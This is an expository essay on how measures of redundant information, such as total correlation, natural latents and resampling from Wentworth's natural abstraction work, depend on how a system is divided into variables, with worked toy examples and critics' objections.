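# How redundant information depends on the way a system is divided into parts

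## Redundant information and why it is counted over parts

Information is redundant when several parts of a system each carry it. In a spinning gear, for example, the rotation speed is redundant because an engineer can work it out from almost any small patch of the metal by averaging the motion of the patch's atoms about the axle. Details such as the thermal jiggling of a patch's atoms are not redundant, because examining a distant patch doesn't help the engineer guess them.

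The example comes from John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment, who used it in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022) to explain why some concepts serve people better than others. He considers rotation speed a good summary of a gear because people can learn it from many places and use it to predict what they will find in many others. He explains the concept "pencil" in the same way, since anyone who has examined a few pencils learns that they tend to be wood around a graphite core and can apply that to the next one. His account builds on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture that the world contains summaries which many different kinds of mind would arrive at independently. Redundancy is a proposal for identifying those summaries. However, the number of places that carry a piece of information depends on what is counted as one place.

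In the gear example, "any patch" has to mean any patch big enough for the atoms' thermal motion to average out. Wentworth describes patches of a hundred or so atoms. In iron at room temperature, the thermal speed of an atom in any given direction is roughly 200 metres per second, and the average over a hundred atoms still fluctuates by about 20 metres per second. That is more than the rim speed of a ten-centimetre gear at 3,000 revolutions a minute. A patch of a million atoms, some 23 nanometres across, reduces the error to about 0.2 metres per second.

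### Entropy, mutual information and total correlation

Information theory measures uncertainty and sharing in bits. The entropy of a variable X is the average uncertainty about its value,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over the values X can take. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has none. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

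I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

Total correlation extends the idea to any number of parts. It is the sum of the parts' entropies minus the entropy of the whole,

TC(X₁,…,Xₙ) = H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁,…,Xₙ),

and it is zero exactly when the parts are independent.

A simplified gear shows how these quantities behave. Suppose the gear turns clockwise or anticlockwise with equal probability, and each of three patches carries the direction, D, and its own fair coin flip, which represents the local jiggling. Each patch has an entropy of 2 bits. Two patches together have 3 bits, since they share D, so their mutual information is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 bit. All three together have 1 + 3 = 4 bits, so their total correlation is 6 − 4 = 2 bits. Each further patch adds 1 bit, so the total correlation of n patches is n − 1 bits, one for each copy of D after the first.

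Total correlation does not always measure copied information. Suppose two fair coins are independent, and a third variable equals 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Any two of the three variables are independent, so their mutual information is zero. The three entropies add up to 3 bits, but the joint entropy is only 2 bits, so the total correlation is 1 bit. This bit comes from a constraint on all three variables together, since no variable holds a copy of anything in another. Distinguishing the coins from the gear requires looking at what a summary would have to contain.

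### Mediation, redundancy and natural latents

A latent is a summary variable, usually written Λ, that a modeller introduces to explain or predict the parts. In the toy gear, the direction D is the obvious candidate. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) set two conditions for a good latent in *Natural Latents*.

The first is mediation: the parts are independent of one another once one knows the latent. In symbols,

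P(x₁,…,xₙ | Λ) = P(x₁ | Λ) × … × P(xₙ | Λ).

D satisfies this, because once the direction is known, only the private coin flips remain. Real systems satisfy it approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell quantify the error with a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Here it equals the total correlation that remains among the parts given Λ.

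The second condition is redundancy, and it comes in two strengths. Strong redundancy holds when one can recover the latent from any single part, so that H(Λ|Xᵢ) = 0 for every i, or is at most some small error ε in the approximate case. Weak redundancy holds when one can still recover the latent after leaving out any one part. A latent that satisfies mediation and redundancy over given parts is a natural latent, and a strong natural latent if the redundancy is strong. (Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper uses the strong condition throughout and drops the adjective.)

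Either condition is trivial to satisfy alone. The complete state of the system always mediates, since knowing it leaves nothing uncertain, and a constant is always redundant. Meeting both conditions with one latent is more restrictive, because every mediator determines every redundant variable. Let Λ be any variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂, and let R be any variable that one can work out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Given Λ, the two parts are independent, so the R obtained from X₁ is independent of the R obtained from X₂. But these are always equal, so R is independent of itself given Λ. Only a constant is independent of itself, so R has just one possible value once Λ is known.

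It follows that every mediator determines a strong natural latent, and that a strong natural latent determines every other strongly redundant variable. A strong natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for the dependence between the parts and the largest that can be determined from each part alone. Two strong natural latents over the same parts must therefore determine each other, even if two people came up with them separately.

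The result also holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met, which matters because they are rarely met exactly outside toy examples. Wentworth and Lorell work through a case in which someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median of the first batch can nearly be recovered from the second, with an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty left, mostly from coins that are very close to fair. By their theorem, the bias therefore determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

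Strong redundancy requires every single part to carry all of the latent's information about the system, as *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* (2024) points out. One roll of a die reveals little about its bias, but any 999 rolls out of a thousand give nearly the same estimate as the full set, so the bias is weakly but not strongly redundant over single rolls. A system can also have a weak natural latent but no strong one, as in the example of the two coins and the variable that compares them. Any two of the three variables determine the third, so the complete state is a weak natural latent. A strongly redundant variable would have to be a function of each coin separately, and since the coins are independent, only a constant qualifies. But a constant does not mediate, because the three variables depend on one another.

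### From chosen boundaries to resampling

Wentworth and Lorell start from a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous: two models can make exactly the same predictions and have entirely different internal structures. If this were the usual outcome, people could not count on sharing concepts, but in practice their concepts mostly match. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024) gives the example of a child learning the word "dog". There are 2^(2^8,000,000) ways to sort one-megabyte images into dogs and non-dogs, and picking one by brute force would take about 2^8,000,000 labelled examples. Children need only one to five, so they must already have a short list of candidate concepts. Other speakers, who have met different dogs, must have roughly the same list. Information that can be recovered from any typical sample of dogs is a good candidate for the list, because it does not depend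 on which dogs each person has seen.

Before turning to redundancy, Wentworth described an abstraction in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) as a summary of the information that survives over a long distance, by analogy with the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. The theorem considers a chain of variables, or messages, in which each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. Information about the first message can never increase along the chain or fall below zero, so it must level off. Once it has, each step passes on the remaining information almost perfectly, which is possible only if some function of one message equals, with near certainty, some function of the next. Wentworth calls such an equality a deterministic constraint, and any information that no such constraint carries is eventually lost.

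In a physical system, the messages are nested boundaries, each separating everything inside it from everything outside. When someone measures a toaster's temperature from across the room, the messages are successive layers of air. For a box of gas, they can be snapshots of all the molecules at successive times, and chaotic collisions erase nearly all the information except the energy, the number of molecules and the volume.

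In one of Wentworth's examples, someone cuts a piece of string to match another, with a small random error σ, then cuts a third to match the second, and so on. After a hundred cuts, the accumulated error is about 10σ. If they instead cut two new strings to match each old one, the average length of each generation stays within about σ of the original, however long the process runs. No single string is a reliable record of the original length, but the information survives because many strings carry it.

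The theorem's weakness is that the modeller picks the boundaries, and an account of what the world itself makes salient should not depend on that choice. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan imagined a house with two directional antennas, one beaming out *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth agreed that boundaries drawn along one beam could give different abstractions from boundaries drawn along the other, and a chain drawn in a third direction might pick up nothing.

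*Abstractions as Redundant Information* replaces the boundaries with a procedure. The procedure starts with variables X₁ to Xₙ, their joint distribution, and an actual value for each. It then picks one variable at random, discards its value, and draws a new one from its distribution given all the others, repeating this step many times. The redundant information is the information about the initial values that remains in the final ones, that is, the mutual information between the two.

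Wentworth uses a collection of human genomes as an illustration. If one genome is discarded and redrawn based on the rest, the new version matches the others wherever they all agree. Where 10% of them have a mutation, the new version has it about 10% of the time. Redrawing therefore preserves the information the genomes share but loses whatever was specific to the discarded one.

On the toy gear the procedure gives 1 bit. Each redraw replaces a patch's private coin flip and restores D from the other patches. The result is the same for three patches or three thousand, whereas total correlation grows with each added patch. On the two coins and their comparison the procedure gives 2 bits, because any two variables determine the third, so redrawing never changes anything. In a finite system, a quantity survives an unlimited number of redraws only if it is weakly redundant, meaning that the remaining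 parts determine it whichever part one discards.

"Fix" has to mean "determine exactly", which is an awkward requirement. Wentworth gives the example of a coin flip and a written record of it that is wrong 10% of the time. The record shares about 0.53 bits with the coin. But if the two are redrawn in turn, each given the other's current value, then after ten redraws the latest value matches the original record only about 55% of the time, and in the long run all the information is lost.

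When a system has many parts, the information can be lost very slowly. Suppose a stick is measured 10,000 times independently, each time with an error of a millimetre, and we then alternate between redrawing the length and redrawing the measurements. A hundred rounds shift the estimated length by little more than a tenth of a millimetre, but a million rounds shift it by more than a centimetre. What counts as conserved therefore depends on the number of rounds relative to the number of measurements. Wentworth handles this by considering infinitely large systems, and says he is leaving the order of the limits for a mathematician to tidy up.

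Unlike the Telephone Theorem, the redrawing procedure doesn't require the modeller to choose a direction. Suppose some information travels down a chain of nested, non-overlapping boundaries, so that one can work it out from each boundary far enough along. Redrawing a single variable disturbs at most one of those boundaries, so the information survives in the others. Since this holds for every chain, the procedure conserves all the information that travels down any chain in this way. Wentworth also claims the converse, that distant variables become independent once one knows everything the procedure conserves, but his argument is a sketch, and he warns that he expects subtle errors in the proofs.

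The procedure needs only a joint distribution over some variables. The hope is that a fact about the world would then determine which summaries are good, and the observer would only have to find them. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* compares forming concepts to choosing books from a shelf on which "the environment (not the agent) is the librarian". Different people may choose different books, but only from those the environment provides.

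### The list of variables

Each of these definitions starts from a list of variables, X₁ to Xₙ. Total correlation sums over the list, mediation requires its members to be independent given the latent, redundancy requires that the latent can be recovered from any one member or from all but any one, and resampling redraws one member at a time. Wentworth and Lorell make explicit the assumption that the system has been divided into parts. Their two agents may use completely different latents, but the proof requires them to agree, or come to agree, on some way to break up what they observe into separate variables. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture these variables as separated in space or time, though the mathematics does not depend on it.

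Researchers divide systems into parts in several ways. The parts can be atoms, as when a gear is described by the position and velocity of each of its atoms. They can be spatial cells, such as well-separated chunks of a gas near equilibrium, each of which is enough to estimate the temperature. They can be time slices, such as snapshots of an isolated gas, which all give the same energy. They can also be separate observations, as when the variables are the individual dogs that somebody has met.

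The same physical object can be divided into parts in several of these ways. A gas can be treated as a set of molecules, a set of regions or a sequence of moments, and all the definitions above apply in each case. Resampling removes the choice of boundaries from Wentworth's account, but it starts from a distribution over X₁ to Xₙ, and critics of the programme have asked where that list of variables comes from.

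## How the count changes when parts are merged, split, regrouped or recombined

A modeller can change the list of variables that describes a system without changing the system itself. They can merge two parts, split one part, sort the same small pieces into different groups, replace several variables with invertible functions of them all, or list the same quantity twice. Each of these changes can alter the amount of redundant information, in some cases from its largest possible value to zero. The size of the change follows from the definitions of entropy and total correlation, usually in a few lines of arithmetic.

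### Merging and splitting

Suppose a modeller starts with fine parts X₁ to Xₙ and merges them into larger parts G₁ to Gₘ, so that each fine part goes into exactly one larger part. Merging does not change the entropy of the whole system, H(whole). The total correlation over the fine parts is

TC(fine) = Σᵢ H(Xᵢ) − H(whole).

Adding and subtracting the entropies of the merged parts gives

TC(fine) = [Σₖ H(Gₖ) − H(whole)] + Σₖ [Σ_{i in Gₖ} H(Xᵢ) − H(Gₖ)].

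The first bracket is the total correlation between the merged parts. Each term in the second sum is the total correlation inside one merged part. Therefore

TC(fine) = TC(between merged parts) + Σₖ TC(inside Gₖ).

Merging parts lowers the count or leaves it unchanged, because total correlation is never negative. Merging all the parts into one leaves a count of zero, since all the redundancy is then inside that part. Splitting a part raises the count by the total correlation among its pieces.

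*Estimating Total Correlation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2020) proves the identity for two groups. *The Design of Global Correlation Quantifiers and Continuous Notions of Statistical Sufficiency* (2019) proves the inequality for any number of groups, using the fact that the entropy of a merged part is at most the sum of the entropies of its pieces.

Merging just two parts, A and B, lowers the count by exactly their mutual information, I(A;B). A modeller who merges one part at a time until nothing is left to merge therefore obtains the chain rule,

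TC(X₁,…,Xₙ) = I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁,X₂;X₃) + … + I(X₁,…,Xₙ₋₁;Xₙ).

The individual terms depend on the order of the merges, but their sum does not.

Three patches of the toy gear have a total correlation of 2 bits. Merging two of them removes the 1 bit they share from the total and leaves the 1 bit shared between the merged patch and the third. The total correlation is 999 bits when a gear is divided into a thousand such patches and 3 bits when the same gear is divided into four quadrants. In both cases the parts share only one bit, the gear's direction of rotation.

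Merging the two independent coins leaves the total correlation at 1 bit, because the coins share no information. The total correlation falls only when the modeller also merges the variable that compares them. The size of the fall depends on which parts the modeller merges as well as on how many.

A description rarely has a finest level, so we usually can't settle the matter by always using the finest partition, which gives the largest count. For example, a single variable with three equally likely values has no redundancy when treated as one part. If a modeller writes it as two binary digits, using the codes 00, 01 and 10, each digit has an entropy of 0.918 bits and the pair has an entropy of log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, so the digits share 0.25 bits.

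There are also many ways to partition a system. *The Design of Global Correlation Quantifiers* uses Stirling numbers of the second kind to count the ways of grouping N variables into n parts. Four variables can be grouped into two parts in 7 ways, and into any number of parts in 15 ways. For ten variables, the total across any number of parts is 115,975.

### Regrouping the same cells

Two partitions can also differ without either being a merged version of the other. For example, a system might have four cells, one for each combination of place (left or right) and moment (early or late). At both moments, the left place holds a bit A and the right place holds a bit B, where A and B are independent fair coin flips. The cells' entropies add up to 4 bits and their joint entropy is 2 bits, so their total correlation is 2 bits.

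If a modeller groups the cells by time, each part contains the pair (A, B). The two parts have 2 bits each and 2 bits together, so they share 2 bits. If the modeller groups them by place, one part contains A twice and the other contains B twice. The parts then have 1 bit each and 2 bits together, so they share nothing.

The merging identity gives a total of 2 bits for either grouping. If the cells are grouped by time, both bits are shared between the parts, because the two cells in each moment are independent. If they are grouped by place, each part contains 1 bit, which is not included in a count between parts.

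*Estimators for Multivariate Information Measures in General Probability Spaces* (2018) uses a system with the same structure to test a method for estimating total correlation from data. The system has four variables in two pairs, and each pair has its own random switch that sets both variables to zero together. The pairs are independent of each other, so the total correlation is the sum of the mutual information within each pair.

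The latents change with the grouping too. Over the two moments, the pair (A, B) is a strong natural latent, since either moment determines it and it determines both moments. Over the two places, the only strong natural latent is a constant, which mediates because the places are independent. Over the four cells there is no strong natural latent. It would have to be a function of A alone and also of B alone, so it could only be a constant, and a constant does not mediate here because the two cells at each place always agree. The pair (A, B) is still a weak natural latent over the cells, because any three of them determine it.

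Time also allows a choice of spacing. Suppose the left place contains one more variable, S, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and flips with probability 0.01 at each step. After t steps, the probability that S differs from its starting value is

pₜ = (1 − 0.98ᵗ)/2.

The factor 0.98 is the chance of staying the same minus the chance of flipping, and each further step multiplies the correlation by 0.98. Two values of S taken t steps apart share 1 − h(pₜ) bits, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

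Two moments of the whole system share this amount plus the 2 bits from A and B. A modeller who wants a latent for the two moments must decide whether to include S. Leaving S out weakens mediation, because the two moments remain dependent through S, but including S's early value weakens redundancy, because the later moment does not fully determine that value.

| Steps between the two moments | Bits shared by the moments | Mediation error if the latent is (A, B) | Redundancy error if the latent is (A, B, early S) |
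|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.92 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 2.56 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 2.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

A good latent includes S at a spacing of one step and excludes it at a spacing of a hundred. At ten steps, neither choice is good, because both leave an error of around half a bit. Grouping by place gives zero at every spacing, because all the information about S is in the left place.

Wentworth and Lorell describe the general case as timescale separation. Suppose that over T steps of a Markov chain, the kind of chain the Telephone Theorem is about, one component of the state almost certainly stays fixed while the rest loses nearly all information about where it started. The fixed component is then approximately a natural latent between the first state and the state T steps later. In the example, S counts as fixed when T is 1 and as forgotten when T is 100, so the result depends on the modeller's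 choice of T as well as on how fast S flips.

Over 101 consecutive moments instead of two, S alone contributes 100 × 0.92, or about 92 bits, to the total correlation, by the chain rule. If the modeller merges the first fifty moments into one part and the remaining moments into another, S contributes only 0.92 bits, because the two parts share information only through the moments on either side of the boundary.

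### Which conditions survive merging and splitting

The conditions that define a natural latent respond to merging and splitting in different ways. The four cells supply a counterexample for each failure.

| Condition on the latent | After merging | After splitting | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | Holds | Can fail | A constant mediates between the two places. Split each place into its two moments, and two of the four cells are copies of A. |
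| Strong redundancy | Holds | Can fail | Each moment determines the pair (A, B). Split each moment into its two places, and a single cell gives only one of the bits. |
| Weak redundancy | Can fail | Holds | Any three cells determine the pair (A, B). Merge the cells by place and leave out the left place, and A is lost. |

Mediation still holds after merging because disjoint groups of independent variables are independent of each other. For the approximate case, the merging identity applies with the latent held fixed. The total correlation that remains among the fine parts equals what remains among the merged parts plus what remains inside each of them. Merging therefore never increases the mediation error, but splitting can, because it may expose dependence inside a part that the latent did not have to account for.

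Strong redundancy survives merging because extra information never increases uncertainty. If a single patch of a gear determines the direction, so does any larger patch that contains it. Formally, H(Λ|G) ≤ H(Λ|Xᵢ) whenever the merged part G includes Xᵢ. Splitting can destroy strong redundancy, because a piece of a part may contain too little information to determine the latent. For example, an engineer can learn almost nothing about how fast a gear is turning from a single atom.

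Weak redundancy behaves the other way because it requires that a latent can be determined from what remains when any one part is left out. After a part is split, less is left out at a time, so a latent that was weakly redundant before the split still is. Merging parts means more is left out at a time, which can end weak redundancy. If the whole system is a single part, nothing remains when it is left out, so only a constant is weakly redundant.

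A strong natural latent therefore remains one when the modeller merges parts of the system, as long as at least two parts remain, and this helps observers who work at different levels of detail to agree. Merging can break the redundancy of a weak natural latent, however, and splitting can break its mediation.

When parts are merged, total correlation falls or stays the same. So does the amount of weakly redundant information, because resampling conserves it. But the amount of strongly redundant information, meaning the most one is sure to learn from any single part, can rise, because larger parts reveal more.

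| System and partition | Total correlation | What resampling conserves | Strongly redundant information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy gear, three separate patches | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Toy gear, two patches merged | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Two coins and their comparison, all separate | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Two coins merged, comparison separate | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The last two columns are equal whenever there are exactly two parts, because leaving out one part is then the same as looking only at the other. They are also equal for the gear over three patches. For the coins, the three measures have three different values over the finest partition.

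### How large a chunk has to be

The coin of unknown bias shows what merging can achieve when no small part reveals the latent. Let θ be the probability of heads, and suppose that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the outset. A particular sequence of n flips with k heads then has probability

P = ∫₀¹ θᵏ(1−θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dθ = 1 / [(n+1) C(n,k)],

where C(n,k) is the number of sequences of n flips that contain k heads. Every value of k from 0 to n is equally likely, so the entropy of n flips is

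H(n) = log₂(n+1) + the average of log₂ C(n,k) over k = 0,…,n.

The formula gives an entropy of 1 bit for one flip and 1.918 bits for two, so two single flips share 2 − 1.918 = 0.082 bits. The entropy is 364.56 bits for 500 flips and 725.73 bits for 1,000, so two halves of 500 flips share 2 × 364.56 − 725.73 = 3.39 bits, about forty times as much as two single flips.

The merging identity accounts for the rest of the dependence. A thousand separate flips have a total correlation of 1,000 − 725.73 = 274.27 bits. This total is large, even though only one number is unknown, because each flip is slightly predictable from the others, by about 0.28 bits on average once a person has seen many of them, and these small amounts add up over a thousand flips. When the modeller merges the flips into two halves, 270.88 bits of the total correlation become internal to the halves and 3.39 bits remain between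 them.

The remaining figure is closer to what people mean by the flips' information about the coin. After 500 flips of a nearly fair coin, an estimate of the bias has a standard error of about 0.02. Two such estimates can distinguish roughly ten ranges of bias, and log₂ 10 is about 3.3 bits. Making each half four times as long adds only about one bit of shared information, because the estimate becomes twice as precise.

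The bias θ mediates exactly at every chunk size, so larger chunks improve only the redundancy condition. A flip of a coin with known bias has an average entropy of 1/(2 ln 2) = 0.7213 bits over all biases, so n flips with total entropy H(n) contain H(n) − 0.7213n bits about θ. For a thousand flips, this is 4.38 bits. One flip contains 0.28 bits and leaves out 4.10, half of the flips contain 3.88 and leave out 0.50, and all but one of the flips leave out less than a thousandth of a bit.

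Wentworth and Lorell discuss the same choice for the die of unknown bias. When they treat each of 1,000 rolls as a part, the error bound they can prove grows with the number of parts. They recommend treating the first 500 rolls and the second 500 as two parts instead, because they expect this kind of chunking to give much better bounds in general.

With only three flips, no chunking helps. All eight sequences are possible, with probability 1/4 for each of the two uniform sequences and 1/12 for each of the other six. Suppose some latent is weakly redundant, so that any two flips determine it exactly. Changing one flip leaves the other two unchanged, so it cannot change the latent. Changing one flip at a time can turn any of the eight sequences into any other, so the latent must be a constant. The three flips are dependent, with a total correlation of 3 − 2.792 = 0.208 bits, so a constant does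 not mediate. Strong redundancy is a stricter condition, so it fails as well. Merging two of the flips leaves the same eight sequences possible, and changing one part at a time still connects them all, so the latent must again be a constant.

The argument works for any finite system in which every combination of values is possible. Wentworth and Lorell's general condition for two parts is that an exact natural latent exists only if the parts are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint between them. If every combination is possible, only a constant function can satisfy the constraint, so an exact natural latent exists only when the parts are already independent.

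A thousand flips, like three, have no exact natural latent, but their error is much smaller. Leaving out one of three flips loses 0.15 of the 0.63 bits that the three contain about the bias, while leaving out one of a thousand loses less than 0.001 of 4.38 bits. The constant latent's error also has to be compared with a total. Over three flips it is 0.208 bits, which is all of the dependence that a latent was supposed to explain. How small an error must be for a latent to count as natural is a judgement, and it determines how large the chunks must be.

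### Recombining the variables

Merging, splitting and regrouping all keep the original variables and only move the boundaries between them. Recombining replaces the variables themselves. Suppose two particles have normally distributed positions with the same spread, and the correlation between the positions is 0.9. For two normal variables with correlation ρ, the mutual information is

I = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²),

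which gives −½ log₂ 0.19 = 1.20 bits.

Now describe the particles by the sum and the difference of their positions. The covariance of the sum and the difference is

Cov(X₁ + X₂, X₁ − X₂) = Var(X₁) − Var(X₂) = 0,

because the two spreads are equal. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence, so the sum and the difference share no information at all. Half the sum is the centre of mass of two equal particles, and physicists use it together with the distance between them all the time. Both descriptions determine each other exactly, and yet one contains 1.20 bits of shared information and the other contains none. Critics of the natural abstraction programme have built an objection on this kind of example.

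Turning the position axes by 45 degrees gives the sum and the difference, up to scale. Turning them by 22.5 degrees gives two variables that share 0.82 bits. A modeller can obtain any value from 0 to 1.20 bits by choosing the angle.

Recoding variables within a part, such as switching the first particle's position from metres to feet or an atom's position from Cartesian to polar coordinates, doesn't change total correlation. *The Design of Global Correlation Quantifiers* derives this result for every partition and any smooth invertible change of coordinates that mixes variables only within parts. The result doesn't apply to the sum and difference, because they mix variables across parts.

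The particles are a convenient case because they are normal, but the result holds much more generally. Take any continuous variables X₁ to Xₙ with a joint density, and let F₁ be the cumulative distribution function of X₁, which gives the probability that X₁ is at most a given value. Define

U₁ = F₁(X₁),
U₂ = F₂(X₂ | X₁),
U₃ = F₃(X₃ | X₁, X₂),

and so on, where each F is the cumulative distribution of one variable given the earlier ones. Feeding a continuous variable through its own cumulative distribution always gives a value spread evenly between 0 and 1. So U₁ is uniform. Whatever value X₁ takes, U₂ is also uniform, which means that U₂ is independent of X₁ and hence of U₁. The same step shows that each later U is independent of all the earlier ones.

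The mapping, called the Rosenblatt transformation, is invertible wherever the density is positive. U₁ determines X₁, then X₁ and U₂ determine X₂, and so on. The transformation turns variables with any joint density into independent uniform variables, which have zero total correlation, without losing information.

For the two particles, scaled to unit variance, the transformation keeps X₁ and replaces X₂ with the residual X₂ − 0.9X₁. X₁ and the residual are independent, but so are the sum and the difference, so independence does not determine a single best description either.

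The transformation also works in reverse, turning independent uniform variables into the same number of variables with any joint density, however high its total correlation. If every invertible recombination is allowed, we learn nothing about a continuous system from its count of redundant information, because the count can take any value depending on how we describe the system.

The proof does not show which of these descriptions are convenient or easy to measure. In a gas, the transformed variable for the millionth molecule would generally depend on the positions of all 999,999 before it, through conditional distributions that nobody could compute in practice. Any reason for excluding such variables has to come from something other than the joint distribution.

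Discrete variables are more constrained, because an invertible function of them can only relabel their combinations of values and cannot change the list of probabilities. Sometimes relabelling is enough to remove the redundancy. For example, the written record of the coin flip is wrong 10% of the time. Replacing it with a variable that shows whether the record and the flip differ gives a fair coin and an independent variable that equals 1 with probability 0.1. Relabelling can also remove exact copies. In the toy gear, a modeller can keep the direction in the first patch and replace the direction in each other patch with a record of whether it differs from the first. That record is always "no", so the total correlation drops to zero.

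But no such relabelling removes the redundancy between the two binary digits that encode a three-valued variable. Three of their four combinations are equally likely and the fourth is impossible. A relabelling can change which combination is impossible, but the digits share 0.25 bits in all four cases, because swapping the names 0 and 1 in one or both digits turns any case into any other. The redundancy can be removed only by using variables of a different size, one that takes all three values and another that is constant, which amounts to putting the whole system into one part.

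The converse also fails for discrete variables. Rotating the axes makes two independent normal variables with unequal spreads correlated. But two independent fair coins have four equally likely combinations, and relabelling them leaves all four equally likely, so any two binary variables made by recombining the coins share no information. The result for continuous variables therefore does not carry over to every discrete system, though it covers the toy gear and any other system whose redundancy consists of exact copies.

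### Copying a variable

A modeller can also raise the count by listing a variable twice. By the chain rule, adding a part Y to a list raises the total correlation by the mutual information between Y and everything already on the list. If Y is a copy of an existing variable, the joint entropy does not change but the sum of the entropies grows by H(Y), so the count rises by H(Y).

The *Total Correlation* page in the documentation for dit, a Python library that computes information measures, shows the same arithmetic. Two, three and four identical copies of a fair coin flip have total correlations of 1, 2 and 3 bits.

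Copying can also make private information look redundant. Suppose a modeller lists the toy gear's first patch twice, making four parts. The total correlation rises from 2 bits to 4, because the duplicated patch has an entropy of 2 bits. Resampling now conserves 2 bits instead of 1, since redrawing the first patch restores its private coin flip from the duplicate. The direction of rotation no longer mediates, because the patch and its duplicate have the same coin flip even when the direction is known. The four parts have no strong natural latent, but they have a weak one, which consists of the direction and the duplicated patch's coin flip.

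The problem is worse for continuous variables. An exact copy adds infinitely many bits, in principle, because the two entries agree to every decimal place. A noisy copy adds a finite amount that depends on the noise. If a particle's position is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, a reading with an independent normal error of standard deviation 0.1 millimetres shares ½ log₂(1 + 100) = 3.33 bits with the position. Reducing the error to 0.01 millimetres raises this to 6.64 bits.

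Merging a duplicate with its original removes exactly the bits that the duplicate added. But the modeller has to know which entries are duplicates, and the joint distribution does not always show this. If two thermometers always give the same reading, their readings have the same joint distribution as one thermometer's reading written down twice. The two thermometers should still count as two sources of evidence, and the two written readings as one.

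## The view that counting copies presupposes a choice of parts

Critics of the natural abstraction programme doubt that redundancy can explain which concepts are natural, because the count changes so easily. Two particles lose their shared information when a physicist describes them by their centre of mass and separation, for example, and nothing in the definitions forbids the change. The critics conclude that redundant information belongs to a system together with somebody's division of it into parts. One can set out their argument as four premises and a conclusion:

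1. Every available definition of redundant information, whether it uses the Telephone Theorem, resampling or latents, starts from a list of variables.
2. People can describe one system with different lists that determine each other completely, and the definitions then give different answers.
3. Physicists routinely use some of the conflicting lists, so the conflict doesn't depend on contrived descriptions.
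4. No existing theory takes a system and returns the right list.

Therefore, a count of redundant information describes a system under a particular division, and nobody can currently obtain it from the system alone.

Anyone can check the premises about definitions and transformations with a little algebra. The premise that no theory gives the right list of parts is less secure, because it describes only the current state of research and one successful theory would refute it. The critics allow that one list may seem intuitively right in many practical settings, but they consider even this very speculative and add that nobody has a good theory for extracting such a list from a system.

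Two people who agree on a list of variables and their distribution will still calculate the same redundant information, just as drivers can agree on a car's speed by measuring it against the road. But the argument weakens the further claim that many kinds of mind would independently arrive at the same summaries. They would first have to arrive at the same list of variables, or at lists similar enough to give the same summaries. Redundancy can't explain that agreement, because every calculation of redundancy starts from a list.

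### What follows if only reasonable descriptions count

If every invertible recombination is allowed, the count for a continuous system can take any value. Allowing only the descriptions that a physicist might use removes most of this arbitrariness, but some large differences remain.

Suppose a small object contains a hundred particles of equal mass, and consider their positions along one line. Nobody knows exactly where the object is, and each particle also has its own random offset within it. Let the positions be normally distributed, with a correlation of ρ = 0.9 between any two. This means that the uncertainty about the object's location is three times the typical offset of a particle. The total correlation of N such positions is

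TC = −½ [(N−1) log₂(1−ρ) + log₂(1 + (N−1)ρ)],

which gives 161 bits for a hundred particles. Any one particle provides a reasonable estimate of the object's location, so the location is highly redundant.

A physicist could equally well describe the particles by their centre of mass and the displacements of 99 of them from it. The hundredth displacement follows from the others because all hundred add up to zero. The centre of mass is independent of the displacements, so it is now the only variable that contains information about the object's location. The total correlation falls to 2.6 bits, all of it among the displacements.

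Jacobi coordinates are another standard choice for problems with several bodies. They give the position of the second particle relative to the first, the third relative to the centre of mass of the first two, and so on. The last variable is the centre of mass of all the particles. For equally correlated normal positions, these hundred variables are independent.

| Description of the hundred particles | Total correlation | Variables that reveal the object's location |
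|---|---|---|
| The position of each particle | 161 bits | All 100, approximately |
| The centre of mass and 99 displacements from it | 2.6 bits | The centre of mass |
| Jacobi coordinates | 0 bits | The centre of mass |

Allowing only recombinations that mix a few variables at a time is not enough to exclude the last two descriptions. A physicist can reach Jacobi coordinates in 99 steps that each mix only two variables. Each step replaces the centre of mass of the particles so far and the position of the next particle with a new centre of mass and a separation. The critics point out that, in general, many small recombinations of overlapping groups can add up to one that involves many variables. A workable restriction therefore has to specify which final variables are acceptable, as Wentworth does when he appeals to locality to rule out variables that mix distant places.

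If only reasonable descriptions are allowed, the objection no longer shows that the count could be anything, but it still shows that standard descriptions of one object can differ on whether its location is redundant. This is a problem for the natural abstraction hypothesis, since an object's location is among the most plausible candidates for a shared concept. However, both descriptions that remove the redundancy include the centre of mass as an explicit variable, so it is easy to find in all three descriptions, even though it is redundant in only one.

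### Copies of a quantum state

Quantum physics has its own theory of redundant information, quantum Darwinism, which addresses how people can agree on what they see. An observer who measures an unknown quantum state usually changes it, so a second observer who measures the same system may find something different. Yet any number of people can look at a chair and agree where it is. *Redundant Records of the Past* (Strasberg 2026) quotes a 1950 letter in which Erwin Schrödinger told Albert Einstein that the idea of a real world rests on the common experience of many individuals.

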